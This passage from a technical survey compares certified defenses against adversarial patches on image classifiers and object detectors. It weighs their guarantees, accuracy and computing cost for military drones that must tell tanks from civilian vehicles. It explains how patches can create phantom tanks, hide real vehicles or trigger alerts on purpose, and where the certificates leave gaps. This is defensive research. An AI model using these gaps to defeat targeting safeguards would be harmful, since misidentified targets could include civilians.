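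Other papers certify detectors under different threat models. *VerifIoU* (2024) extends interval bound propagation, the method of the first patch certificate, to bounding boxes. It calculates how far the IoU of a predicted box around an airport runway can fall when an attacker changes the image within set limits. The method assumes a single box and leaves YOLO detectors and non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, to future work. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies detection and a minimum IoU for systems that combine several sensors, but against semantic attacks, which transform the scene instead of overwriting one region of the image.

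*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a detection task with a goal close to ObjectSeeker's. A verifier had to prove that at least one box would still predict the same object with sufficient confidence after any bounded change to the input. To make this feasible, the organizers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used images of 52 × 52 pixels, which have one sixty-fourth as many pixels as the images in DetectorGuard's tests.

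*LipSSD* (2026) puts a Lipschitz constraint on a detector, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input. Such limits are most useful when the attacker can alter each pixel only slightly. An attacker with a patch can change pixels from black to white, which usually makes the limit on the output too loose to prove that a bounding box will remain.

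## Can a certificate rule out objects that are not there?

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker certify only recall. Their certificates do not limit how many false boxes a patch can add, so a phantom-object attack could still make either system report a tank on an empty road. Certificates against false reports exist for multi-label classifiers, which list the kinds of object in an image without locating them.

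### How phantoms get past the certified detectors

ObjectSeeker keeps every box that its detector draws on the unmasked image, so if a patch makes the detector draw a "tank" box there, that box appears in the output. Half-images in which the patch is still visible can add more false boxes. Xiang and colleagues leave this kind of attack to an additional filter, which they describe as empirical. The filter would classify the contents of each box and remove boxes with inconsistent labels.

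A phantom can even appear on top of a certified object. Suppose a bus has a certificate and an attacker attaches a patch to it. ObjectSeeker will still return a "bus" box, but it may also return a "tank" box in the same place, because boxes with different labels do not count as duplicates. The certificate still holds, since it requires only one correct box.

DetectorGuard also lets phantom objects through, because it keeps a box even if its certified classifier finds nothing inside. Xiang and Mittal acknowledge that a phantom-object attack can cause this mismatch.

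Xiang and Mittal also propose a remedy, an auxiliary classifier that checks the contents of each box, corrects the label and drops the box if it detects only background. This should work when the patch fills a small part of a large false box, but when the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may accept the false object. They consider this acceptable because the box correctly locates the patch, and a patch has no defined class label. However, a correctly located patch is little help to someone who has to decide whether to fire at an object labeled "tank".

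The filter can also undo the protection against hiding. As Xiang and Mittal describe it, the filter runs after DetectorGuard has checked for signs of an object that no box accounts for. An attacker could leave the detector's box on a truck, so that the check passes, and make the auxiliary classifier label the truck "background". The filter would then delete the box, and the system would return neither a box nor an alert. To keep the original guarantee, the defender would also have to prove that the auxiliary classifier never rejects the truck.

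### Setting off the alert on purpose

An attacker may want DetectorGuard to raise an alert. The simplest way is an ordinary hiding attack on a certified object, because the certificate guarantees an alert whenever the detector misses that object. The attacker cannot hide the object silently, but can still stop the system from reporting anything else, because DetectorGuard returns no boxes during an alert. In their tests, Xiang and Mittal counted every real object in such an image as missed.

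A patch can also cause an alert where there is no object. DetectorGuard does not limit positive local scores, and the classification windows that a 32-pixel patch can influence cover an area of up to 22 × 22 grid cells. If the patch produces high enough scores, the system could mark much of that area as an object. The clustering step needs only 24 marked cells within three cells of a central cell to form a cluster. If the ordinary detector draws no box there, the system raises an alert, and if it does draw one, the output may include an object that is not there.

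Returning the ordinary detector's boxes with the alert would reduce the damage without weakening the certificate, which requires only a box or an alert. The operator would still see the other vehicles, and the position of the unexplained marks would show where to look. But an automatic system would need a rule for what to do during an alert.

### Any mask or every mask

ObjectSeeker keeps an object if the detector finds it on at least one suitable masked image. The opposite rule would keep an object only if the detector finds it on every masked image. Neither rule handles both kinds of attack, as a small example shows.

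For example, a defense might divide an image into four vertical strips and make four masked copies, each with one strip blanked out. The attacker's patch lies entirely in strip 2, so only blanking out that strip removes it. In one scene, a truck close to the camera spans all four strips, and the patch makes the detector miss it in every copy where the patch is visible. In another, the road is empty, and the patch makes the detector report a truck.

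| Scene | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | Any mask | Every mask | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real truck, hiding patch | nothing | truck | nothing | nothing | truck | nothing | nothing |
| Empty road, phantom patch | truck | nothing | truck | truck | truck | nothing | truck |

The any-mask rule finds the real truck but also accepts the phantom, while the every-mask rule rejects both. A majority vote misses the real truck and accepts the phantom, because the patch controls three of the four results.

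More generally, suppose m of n masks cover the patch and the detector is correct on those m images. A real truck then gets at least m votes, and a phantom gets at most n − m. A vote can separate them in every case only if m is greater than n − m, so more than half of the masks must cover the patch. For this to hold wherever the patch lies, the masks must blank out more than half of the image on average. Column smoothing meets this condition by showing the classifier only a narrow column at a time. ObjectSeeker's masks cannot meet it, because each of its 60 lines produces two masks and at most one of them covers the patch. The patch therefore stays visible in at least 60 of the 120 masked images.

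The every-mask rule also causes misses when there is no attack. If a truck fits inside one of the four strips, the mask for that strip hides it, and the rule drops it. With ObjectSeeker's masks, the rule would drop every object that does not cross all 60 lines, which is nearly every object.

A second round of masking, as in PatchCleanser, can resolve the conflict in the four-strip example. Mask 2 produces the minority answer in both scenes, so the system keeps it in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. If the detector recognizes the truck with any two strips blanked out, the answer for the first scene remains "truck", and the system returns it. On the empty road, the answer remains "nothing", and the system returns that. This works for a yes-or-no question about the whole image. A detector would also have to match the boxes that belong to the same object across different masked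 images.

### When a fake tank and a real one give the same image

No amount of masking helps if the patch can hold a convincing picture of the whole object. Let x be a photograph of an empty field and z a photograph of the same field with a real tank. Suppose the tank and its shadow fit inside a region that the threat model allows, and the two photographs are identical everywhere else. The attacker may fill this region with any pixels, including those of z. The attacked version of x is then exactly z:

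x ⊙ r + z ⊙ (1 − r) = z,

where r is zero inside the region and one outside it.

An adversarial patch can make an image of an empty field identical to an image of the same field with a real tank in it. A system that sees only this image must give the same answer in both cases. If it reports a tank, the attacker has created a phantom in the empty field. If it reports nothing, it misses the real tank even without an attack. A proof that no patch can produce a false tank in the empty field would therefore also prove that the system misses a real tank of that size in that place. Better training cannot remove this conflict. The system would need other information, such as depth or a second view.

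A defender might try to avoid the problem by ignoring masks that cover the reported object, since no detector could find the object behind them. This would still remove a phantom that a patch causes elsewhere in the image, because some mask covers the patch but not the phantom. It would not remove a phantom on the patch itself, because the masks that cover the patch would also cover the phantom, and the system would ignore them.

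The argument applies only to objects that fit inside the allowed region. A 32-pixel patch cannot contain a complete picture of a tank 200 pixels long, so the argument does not rule out a proof against phantoms of that size. Such a proof would have to show that the patch cannot exploit the detector's ability to recognize a tank from a small part.

### Certificates for labels instead of boxes

*WIP* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2024) introduced Multi-Label PatchCleanser, which offers guarantees against both missing and false labels. A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, such as whether the image contains a dog. The defense applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to each prediction. PatchCleanser's proof then applies to each class separately and covers predictions of "no dog" as well as "dog".

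For each image, the verifier counts three things:

- the classes that are present and certified (TP), which the system is sure to report
- the classes that are absent but not certified (FP), which an attacker might add
- the classes that are present but not certified (FN), which an attacker might suppress

Certified precision is TP / (TP + FP), and certified recall is TP / (TP + FN). Suppose an image shows a person, a dog and a bicycle, and only the person and the dog have certificates. If the verifier also cannot rule out a false "cat" and a false "horse", certified precision is 2/4 = 50% and certified recall is 2/3 = 67%.

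Jacob and colleagues tested the system on COCO with a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, which covers about 2% of a 448 × 448 image.

| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, clean images | 88.07% | 79.23% |
| With defense, clean images | 92.67% | 61.75% |
| Certified under any allowed attack | 47.36% | 38.55% |

For every 100 correct labels in the test set, the system is certain to return about 39. An attacker could suppress at most 61 and add at most 43 false labels. The proof does not rule out attacks that reach these limits, but an actual attack might achieve much less.

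On clean images, the defense raises precision by almost five points and lowers recall by more than 17. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the masks hide small objects, which removes some false labels but also some correct ones. The argument about the empty field shows that part of this loss is unavoidable. If the system certifies that a scene contains no dog, it must still answer "no dog" when a real dog appears there and fits inside the 64-pixel square.

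The basic count is too pessimistic when there is only one patch. Suppose an image shows a dog, a bicycle and several people. If a patch in the bottom left corner can remove "dog" and "bicycle" but only a patch near the top can remove "people", each label is vulnerable, but no single patch can remove all three. The verifier can instead count the vulnerable labels for each patch position and use the highest count, which is two in this example. Jacob and colleagues gained about four percentage points in certified precision and recall this way. However, this method guarantees only how many labels survive, not which ones, so a guarantee that one of "tank", "truck" and "person" will survive is of little use to someone looking for tanks.

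*PatchDEMUX*, the 2025 successor, extends the approach to other certified classifiers and uses a vision transformer. Its certified average precision against a 2% patch, counted by patch position, was 44.9% on COCO and 56.0% on VOC. On clean images, the defended system reached 85.3% on COCO and 92.6% on VOC, compared with 91.1% and 96.1% without a defense.

The COCO average covers a steep trade-off between certified precision and certified recall. Certified precision was 95.7% when the confidence threshold was set for a certified recall of 25%, but fell to 56.0% at a recall of 50% and 26.4% at 75%. A user who wants strong protection against false labels must therefore give up the guarantee for about three quarters of the correct ones. Attacks that tried to add labels were weaker than those that tried to remove them, presumably because masks often hide an object that is there but seldom cause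 the classifier to report one that isn't.

These guarantees do not transfer to object detectors, because they apply to labels for the whole image. If a scene contains one real tank, the label "tank" is correct, and ten phantom tanks beside it would not lower certified precision. Cutting the image into tiles and classifying each one would give rough locations, but a patch would cover a larger share of a tile than of the whole image. The 64-pixel patch that covers 2% of a 448 × 448 image covers a third of a 112 × 112 tile, and *PatchDEMUX* reports certified average precision close to zero for patches covering 32% of the image.

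Certified segmentation does give locations, because it labels every pixel. In the defense by Yatsura and colleagues, a patch cannot turn a certified "road" pixel into "vehicle" without triggering a warning. But more than a third of the pixels have no certificate, and these could still form a false vehicle. The percentage of certified pixels also does not show how many false vehicles an attacker could create. *PatchDEMUX*, the newest of these works, notes that certified robustness is harder to define for detection and segmentation than for classification.

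### What each error costs a military user

A missed vehicle can keep moving or open fire, and the operator may not know the detector missed it. If the detector only directs a person's attention, the any-mask rule is the better choice, because the person can reject false boxes. It works less well when there are many phantoms, since each one takes time to check and may delay the response to a real vehicle.

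If the detector's output leads directly to an attack, a phantom on an empty road can waste a munition that could have been used against a real vehicle. This may favor the opponent, because a printed sheet can cost far less than the weapon fired at it. The attack may also reveal where the weapon came from.

For a weapon that uses an object detector, the worst error is attacking the wrong object, such as a civilian bus that the detector labels "tank". If the detector misses a real target, the weapon can sometimes search again or abort, but nobody can undo a strike on a bus. The weapon therefore needs protection against false boxes even more than against missed vehicles, but ObjectSeeker's certificate covers only missed vehicles.

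A system could keep two lists, one of objects found on any masked image and a shorter one of objects that pass a stricter agreement test. An operator could review the first list, and the system could act automatically only on the second. The stricter test would still reject many real vehicles, particularly small ones. It also could not exclude a convincing picture of a tank that fits inside the patch without rejecting real tanks of that size.

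## What do the guarantees cost in accuracy and speed?

A certified defense makes more mistakes on clean images than an undefended model, needs more computation, and guarantees only some of the answers it gets right. PatchCleanser is more accurate than PatchGuard but much slower. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared them in *PATCHCURE* on ImageNet against a 32 × 32 pixel patch, using one RTX A4000 workstation graphics card. PatchCleanser lowered the clean accuracy of ViT-B only from 83.7% to 82.5% and certified 61.1% of images, but speed fell from 191.7 images per second to 2.1. PatchGuard processed 177.4 images per second, with a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%.

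Clean accuracy is 21 percentage points higher than certified accuracy for PatchCleanser and 29 points higher for PatchGuard. This gap is the share of images that the system labels correctly but might mislabel under attack.

Better training recovers some of the lost accuracy. A newer training method raised PatchGuard's clean accuracy to 60.4%, but its certified accuracy only to 27.6%.

### How often the model has to run

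Column smoothing runs the model 224 times on a 224-pixel-wide image. With ResNet-50, this reduced speed from 295.5 images per second to 1.5. The smoothed ViT-B processed 0.8 images per second at its most accurate setting. A faster setting processed 20.5 but lowered certified accuracy from 38.2% to 33.0%.

PatchGuard needs only one run with BagNet, but it is much slower with the column classifier. *PatchCleanser* reports 44 milliseconds per image with BagNet and 4,918 with columns, on an RTX 2080 Ti. Such timings also depend on the software. In the later tests on the A4000, PatchGuard with BagNet took only 11.5 milliseconds, while Clipped BagNet took about 12 in both sets of tests.

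PatchCleanser needs 36 to 666 model runs per image, depending on how often the masked predictions disagree. On the 2080 Ti, it took 672 milliseconds per clean image, about 40 times as long as the undefended ViT, which took 16.7. On the A4000, it processed 2.1 images per second from ImageNet but 3.8 from CIFAR-10, although the images in both sets had been enlarged or cropped to the same size.

PatchCleanser's certificate guarantees the label but not how long the system takes to return it. An attacker can slow the system down with a patch that causes many different predictions, which forces many second rounds. At 16.7 milliseconds per run, 36 runs take 0.6 seconds and 666 take 11.1 seconds. Challenger masking, the variant with at most 71 runs, would need no more than 1.2 seconds. A system with a deadline should use challenger masking or have enough computing power for the worst case.

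Certifying an incoming image can take far more runs. MRCert's simplest certificate tests every combination of up to three masks, which takes 36 + 630 + 7,140 = 7,806 runs with 36 masks.

DetectorGuard runs the detector once and its classifier once. ObjectSeeker always runs the detector 121 times, so an attacker cannot slow it down by causing disagreement.

### PatchCURE: sharing the first layers

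PatchCleanser runs the whole network again for every mask. PatchCURE splits the network after layer k and runs the first part only once, on the unmasked image. It then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to the resulting grid of features and reruns only the remaining layers for each mask.

The first part must have small receptive fields, so that one mask can remove every feature the patch affects. PatchCleanser's proof then applies to masked features instead of masked pixels.

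In an ordinary ViT-B, all 14 × 14 tiles exchange information in each of the 12 main layers. In the first k layers, PatchCURE allows this only within fixed groups of tiles. Xiang and colleagues tried three kinds of group:

- Strips 32 pixels wide that cross the whole image. A 32-pixel patch touches at most two of the seven strips, so six masks are enough.
- Strips 16 pixels wide. The patch touches at most three of 14, which requires 12 masks.
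- Squares of 32 × 32 pixels. The patch touches at most a 2 × 2 block in a grid of 7 × 7, which requires 36 masks.

If every layer takes the same time and all predictions agree in the first round, n masks cost about

k/12 + n(12 − k)/12

full runs of the network. With six masks and k = 6, this is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 runs. With k = 11 it is about 1.4. The measured amounts of computation correspond to 4.3 and 1.6 runs, presumably because some images need a second round. With k = 12, only a simple averaging step and the final classification layer are left to repeat, so the masks cost almost nothing. With k = 0, the network shares no layers and the method is PatchCleanser.

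| Groups in the first part | k | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-pixel strips | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 32-pixel strips | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 32-pixel strips | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 32-pixel strips | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 32-pixel strips | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| 16-pixel strips | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
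| 16-pixel strips | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 32-pixel squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 32-pixel squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The fastest version runs at almost the same speed as the undefended ViT-B. With the same strips, lowering k from 12 to 0 raises clean and certified accuracy by less than four points each and makes the system almost ten times slower. At k = 0, replacing the wide strips with squares raises certified accuracy by another 13.8 points and again makes the system about ten times slower. Squares help because they hide less of the image. Two wide strips cover 29%, three narrow strips cover 21%, and a 2 × 2 block of squares covers 8%. At k = 12 this advantage mostly disappears because each feature then contains information from only 32 × 32 pixels.

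PatchCURE improves considerably on the earlier fast defenses, and only part of the improvement comes from a better network. When Xiang and colleagues used PatchGuard's robust masking on the same network with wide strips, the masking certified 23.1% of images, compared with 44.2% for PatchCURE at nearly the same speed. PatchCURE with k = 11 is also faster and has higher clean and certified accuracy than ECViT, another transformer version of column smoothing, which reached 78.6% clean accuracy, 41.7% certified accuracy and 2.25 images per second.

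These speeds assume a square patch. A long, thin patch that crosses all the strips can corrupt every feature, so the strip versions have the same weakness as column smoothing. The version with wide strips and k = 12 also loses certified accuracy fastest as the patch grows. The square versions are safer if the attacker can choose the patch's shape, but at full speed they reduce clean accuracy to 71.3%.

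A defender who can accept warnings gets more certified images at the same speed. Xiang and colleagues combined the fastest version with the rule from Minority Reports, which returns a label only if all masked predictions agree. The combination certified 64.7% of images at 196.8 images per second. Clean accuracy was also 64.7%, because under this rule an image gets a correct label without a warning only if it meets the condition for a certificate. The other 35% of clean images got a warning or a wrong label. With the full ViT, the same rule certified 74.3% of images at 2.5 images per second.

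Memory can also be a constraint on a small computer. PatchCleanser used 2.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the fastest PatchCURE version used 0.36, about the same as the undefended ViT-B. Using a larger network instead of a lower k takes more memory. PatchCURE with ViT-Large and all layers shared was about as accurate and as fast as ViT-B with k = 9, but needed 1.2 gigabytes instead of 0.5.

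### The costs side by side

For classifiers, the table gives accuracy on ImageNet against a 32-pixel patch and slowdowns calculated from speeds on the A4000. For detectors, it gives average precision on VOC and certified recall for a patch that is on the object and covers 1% of the image, with thresholds set so that the detector finds 80% of objects in clean images.

| System | Model runs per image | Clean score, undefended / defended | Certified | Times slower |
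|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing, ResNet-50 | 224 | 80.1% / 44.4% | 14.0% | about 200 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B | 224 | 83.7% / 73.2% | 38.2% | about 240 |
| Clipped BagNet | 1 | 80.1% / 49.5% | 7.1% | 1.6 |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 1 | 80.1% / 54.6% | 26.0% | 1.7 |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 36–666 | 83.7% / 82.5% | 61.1% | 91 |
| PatchCURE, wide strips, k = 12 | 1, plus repeats of the last step | 83.7% / 78.3% | 44.2% | 1.0 |
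| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | 1 detector, 1 classifier | 94.3% / 93.0% | 12.0% | about 2 |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 121 | 94.3% / 92.9% | 18.0% | about 120 |

The BagNet and ResNet systems are compared with an undefended ResNet-50 with the newer training, which makes their loss of clean accuracy look somewhat larger than it is. ObjectSeeker's slowdown factor equals the number of runs on a single processor.

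For classifiers, PatchCURE provides a moderate guarantee with almost no loss of speed. The table has no equivalent for detectors. The same idea might help ObjectSeeker, whose 121 runs also repeat much of the same computation, but it would require a detector whose early layers have small receptive fields.

### When ObjectSeeker is worth its cost

ObjectSeeker can run faster with fewer lines, because k lines in each direction require 4k + 1 runs of the detector. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certifies more objects when computation is limited to less than about 20 times that of the plain detector, which corresponds to about five lines in each direction (4 × 5 + 1 = 21). Above that limit, ObjectSeeker certifies more, and eventually far more. Using more than 30 lines brings hardly any further gain.

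The earlier example of a truck on columns 100–299 of a 620-pixel-wide image, with a 62-pixel patch in the middle of the truck, shows why a few lines are not enough. Thirty lines in each direction left 60 columns of the truck visible. With only five, the lines are 104 pixels apart, and the nearest vertical ones that miss the patch are at columns 104 and 312. Blanking everything to the right of column 104 leaves four columns of the truck, and no other mask that removes the patch leaves any of it. The detector will almost certainly miss the truck, so the truck gets no certificate.

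### A budget for a drone's computer

With eight graphics processors, ObjectSeeker ran 6.6 times as fast as with one. Further optimizations cut the time to 40 milliseconds per VOC image, or 25 images per second. If the system still runs the detector 121 times per image, that is 3,025 detector runs per second.

A drone's onboard computer will usually be much slower than eight graphics processors. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues describe their tests as closer to cloud use and leave small onboard devices to future work. The table therefore uses assumed detector speeds. It also assumes that DetectorGuard's classifier takes as long as the detector, that each masked run takes as long as an ordinary one, and that the computer runs nothing else.

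| Plain detector, images per second | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, 121 runs | Distance a vehicle covers between ObjectSeeker results at 54 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 0.25 | 60 m |
| 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 m |
| 120 | 60 | 1 | 15 m |
| 240 | 120 | 2 | 8 m |

For example, a computer that runs the detector 60 times per second needs about 2 seconds for the 121 runs behind one ObjectSeeker result. A truck traveling at 54 km/h moves 30 meters in that time. This delay may be acceptable for counting parked vehicles, but it is hardly acceptable for following a moving one.

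If the operator needs five results per second from the same computer, each image can have 60/5 = 12 runs. That is enough for two lines in each direction, which take nine runs, but ObjectSeeker becomes the better choice only with far more. DetectorGuard would easily stay within the 12-run limit, though it guarantees only a box or an alert.

### Ways to save time

Running the masks in parallel does not change the guarantee, but it needs more hardware, which a drone has to carry and power. PatchCleanser can process all 36 first-round masks at once, and then all the second-round pairs. Challenger masking needs fewer runs, but each comparison depends on the winner of the last, so the comparisons have to run one after another. Challenger masking is therefore the better choice on a single small processor, but PatchCleanser's original procedure may be faster in the worst case on a large cluster.

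With fewer masks, the guarantee still covers the same patch but holds for fewer images. When Xiang and colleagues cut PatchCleanser from 36 masks to four, the time per image fell from 672 to 79 milliseconds, certified accuracy fell to 44.3%, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point. PatchCURE now has about the same certified accuracy and is much faster, so there is little reason to save time by reducing the number of masks.

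Xiang and colleagues also suggest smaller input images for ObjectSeeker. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, and the time per run may fall by a similar factor. The patch still covers the same share of the image, but the vehicle has fewer pixels, and a detector that misses it at the lower resolution cannot certify it. The defender has to measure certified recall again at the new size. Resizing also blends pixels at the edge of the patch with their neighbors, so a patch 64 pixels wide may affect a region slightly wider than 32 pixels after halving. The threat model has to allow for this margin.

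Both *PatchCleanser* and *ObjectSeeker* propose checking only some frames of a video, but the guarantee then applies only to those frames. If the camera records 30 frames per second and the computer can run ObjectSeeker once every two seconds, 59 of every 60 frames are unprotected, and a vehicle that crosses the picture in less than two seconds may never appear in a checked frame.

For recorded video, Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on every frame, which keeps the full guarantee. This would suit an analyst reviewing reconnaissance footage, but it is too slow for a drone that has to react during flight.

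## What if there are several patches or scattered elements?

A masking defense needs at least one masked image that contains none of the attacker's pixels. Two patches at opposite ends of a picture violate this condition because no single mask covers both. If whichever patch stays visible always makes the classifier predict "tractor", all 36 of PatchCleanser's first-round predictions agree and the system returns "tractor". A one-patch certificate applies to several patches only if they all fit inside one allowed region, such as two small stickers within the same 32 × 32 square.

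Voting defenses lose their guarantee more gradually. If one patch can touch Δ columns, K patches can touch KΔ, so the top label must lead by more than 2KΔ votes. In a 224-pixel-wide image with 19-pixel columns, two 32-pixel patches require a lead of more than 200 votes. Two 48-pixel patches require a lead of more than 264, which is impossible because only 224 columns vote.

### Trying every combination of masks

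In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues extend their defense to K patches by treating a set of K masks as one mask. If the system tries every set of K masks, at least one set covers all K patches. The original proof combines two masks, so the extended proof combines two sets, and the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every combination of up to 2K masks.

ObjectSeeker needs fewer combinations. It keeps an object if the detector finds it in even one suitable masked image, so K masks are enough to remove K patches. The table shows how many different masked images each approach produces from 40 masks.

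| Patches | Up to K masks (ObjectSeeker's approach) | Up to 2K masks (PatchCleanser's approach) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 820 |
| 2 | 820 | 102,090 |
| 3 | 10,700 | 4.6 million |
| 4 | 102,090 | 100 million |

A program that allows repeated masks would list 123,410 combinations of four masks instead of 102,090, but the extra ones produce no new images.

With its usual 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs 666 classifier runs in the first round to handle two patches, instead of 36 for one patch. At 16.7 milliseconds per run, a clean image on which all predictions agree takes 11 seconds. If the predictions disagree, the system may need up to 66,711 runs, or almost 19 minutes. Challenger masking, which eliminates one candidate per comparison, would need at most 666 + 665 = 1,331 runs, or 22 seconds.

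The number of different masked images in ObjectSeeker grows more slowly with the number of patches than the table suggests, because each mask blanks everything on one side of a line. For example, blanking everything left of column 100 and everything left of column 200 gives the same image as blanking only the second area. Whatever masks the system combines, any visible part is a single rectangle. Forty masks correspond to ten lines in each direction, and pairs of them yield only 530 different images that are not completely blank. These lines can form at most 4,356 different rectangles, including the whole image, however many patches there are.

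This is still a lot of computation for a drone. A computer that runs the detector 60 times per second would need about 9 seconds for the 530 masked images and the original. The usual 30 lines in each direction would produce 4,590 masked images, which would take 77 seconds. A truck traveling at 54 km/h covers more than a kilometer in that time.

### How much of the picture remains

More masks also hide more of the object. Against one patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image, PatchCleanser's test applies two masks of 64 × 64 pixels, which hide at most 16% of the image. If the attacker splits the same area into two patches of about 22 × 22 pixels, the masks shrink to 55 × 55, but the test applies four of them, which together hide up to 24%. Four overlapping masks of this size can completely cover an 89 × 89 pixel object, while the two 64-pixel masks cannot completely cover a square object wider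 than 64 pixels.

Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on 500 images from each of three datasets. The attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both columns.

| Dataset | Certified, one 2% patch | Certified, two 1% patches |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet | 63.2% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 76.6% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, it was 99.0% with the one-patch defense and 98.6% with the two-patch defense. The main drawbacks of the extension are therefore longer computing time and a smaller share of certified images.

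Results for PatchCURE, the faster masking defense, come from the tests of MRCert. Zhou and colleagues point out that MRCert can still certify an image after an attack if the label is correct under any four masks, which is also PatchCURE's condition for two patches. Their results for the voting defense with 19-pixel columns also apply to two patches, because an image that keeps its certificate after one patch keeps its label after a second. Here each patch has the full stated size, so two patches give the attacker twice as many pixels as one.

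| Dataset | Patch width | PatchCURE, one patch | PatchCURE, two patches | Voting, one patch | Voting, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 pixels | 63.5% | 38.7% | 50.9% | at least 30.5% |
| ImageNet | 32 pixels | 53.4% | 15.6% | 41.2% | at least 12.1% |
| ImageNette | 16 pixels | 97.2% | 87.4% | 91.3% | at least 80.5% |
| ImageNette | 32 pixels | 93.7% | 66.7% | 87.6% | at least 57.3% |
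| CIFAR-10 | 16 pixels | 90.0% | 63.3% | 76.9% | at least 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 80.9% | 28.2% | 68.6% | at least 28.6% |

Neither defense certified any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more. The voting defense would need a lead of 264 votes, which is impossible. The PatchCURE version in these tests divides the image into 14 strips, and a 48-pixel patch can touch four of them, so four masks of four strips each can cover the entire image. With 32-pixel patches, each mask covers three strips, so four masks may leave only two strips visible.

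The fastest version of PatchCURE, which uses seven wide strips, fails even earlier. Each mask covers two strips, so four masks can hide all seven, and this version therefore provides no certificate against two such patches.

*PatchDEMUX*, which certifies labels for whole images, could in principle use PatchCleanser's multi-patch masks. It could not then use its own tighter count of vulnerable labels, which assumes a single patch. Zhou and colleagues outline a version of MRCert for any number of patches but leave its formal proof and implementation to future work.

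All of these extensions require the defender to choose K in advance. A system certified for two patches has no guarantee against three, and an attacker can easily add another sticker.

### ObjectSeeker against two patches

In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang and colleagues tested the two-patch extension with the YOLOR detector on 200 VOC images. Each patch covered 0.5% of the image. Average precision on the clean images was 94.4% both with and without the defense.

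| Patch position | One 1% patch, 120 masks, full test set | Two 0.5% patches, 40 masks, 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Far-patch | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Close-patch | 46.7% | 24.6% |
| Over-patch | 18.0% | 5.1% |

The figures are certified recall at T = 0. Recall stays high for far-patches because even ten lines in each direction are only about 9% of the image apart. That is less than a far-patch's minimum distance of 10%, so the whole object remains visible to the detector. Close-patches can sit on opposite sides of the object, so the masks that remove them may cut off both ends.

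Part of the loss probably comes from using fewer lines. The truck from the earlier example occupies columns 100–299 of a 620 × 620 image. Suppose two 44-pixel patches sit at mid-height on columns 140–183 and 220–263. With 30 lines in each direction, the best masks leave 40 columns visible at one end of the truck, compared with 60 for the single patch. With ten lines, they leave only 15 columns or a strip 8 pixels high. More lines would probably certify more objects but would require many more runs of the detector.

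The two-patch figures are estimates rather than full proofs. A 600 × 1,000 pixel image has more than 10¹¹ pairs of patch positions, and Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500. Checking the rest could invalidate some certificates but not add any, so the true certified recall on these 200 images cannot be higher than the reported values.

A complete check should be feasible, because a patch's exact position matters only if it changes which masks cover the patch. In the 620-pixel image, a 44-pixel patch either lies between two neighboring lines or crosses one. That gives 11 + 10 = 21 cases along each axis, or 441 for one patch and 194,481 for two. Many of the unchecked pairs are therefore equivalent to checked ones, so the reported figures may be close to the true values.

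### Netting, foliage, mud and painted marks

Camouflage often consists of many small elements spread over a vehicle. Suppose a vehicle measures 100 × 60 pixels in the image and someone paints six marks on it, each 10 × 5 pixels. The marks change 300 pixels, or 5% of the vehicle.

A defender could treat all six marks as one large patch. This is valid because an attacker may leave some pixels inside a patch region unchanged. If the marks are close together, the region is small and the one-patch certificates still apply. But if they are near the edges of the vehicle, the smallest rectangle around them could measure 90 × 50 pixels and cover 75% of the vehicle, so a mask that removes the rectangle would also remove most of the vehicle. A net draped over the whole vehicle would require a patch region as large as the vehicle, which ObjectSeeker's threat model excludes.

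Treating the marks as six separate patches leaves more of the vehicle visible but requires far more computation. PatchCleanser's test would combine up to 12 masks, and there are 5.6 billion ways to choose 12 masks out of 40. ObjectSeeker would avoid most of this extra computation, but the detector would have to recognize the vehicle from a single rectangle without any marks. If the six marks are evenly spaced in two rows of three, the largest unmarked rectangle on the vehicle is 100 pixels wide and 17 high, or 28% of the vehicle's area. ObjectSeeker's lines would rarely fall exactly along the rectangle's edges, so the detector would usually receive less than that.

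### Limiting the number of changed pixels

Another threat model limits only the number of pixels the attacker may change, which can be anywhere in the image and form any shape. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation (2020), the forerunner of column smoothing, certifies classifiers against such attacks by taking votes that are each based on only k randomly chosen pixels.

A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the k pixels kept. If the attacker changes ρ of the image's d pixels, the share of votes that contain none of them is approximately

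(1 − ρ/d)^k.

A certificate requires this share to be above one half, even if every vote on the clean image is correct. Otherwise the attacker could turn at least half the votes to a wrong label.

For MNIST digits, the best setting kept 45 of 784 pixels. An exact calculation shows that 11 changed pixels leave 52% of the votes untouched, while 12 leave only 49%, so this setting cannot certify any image against more than 11 changed pixels. Images with some wrong votes will have a lower limit or no certificate.

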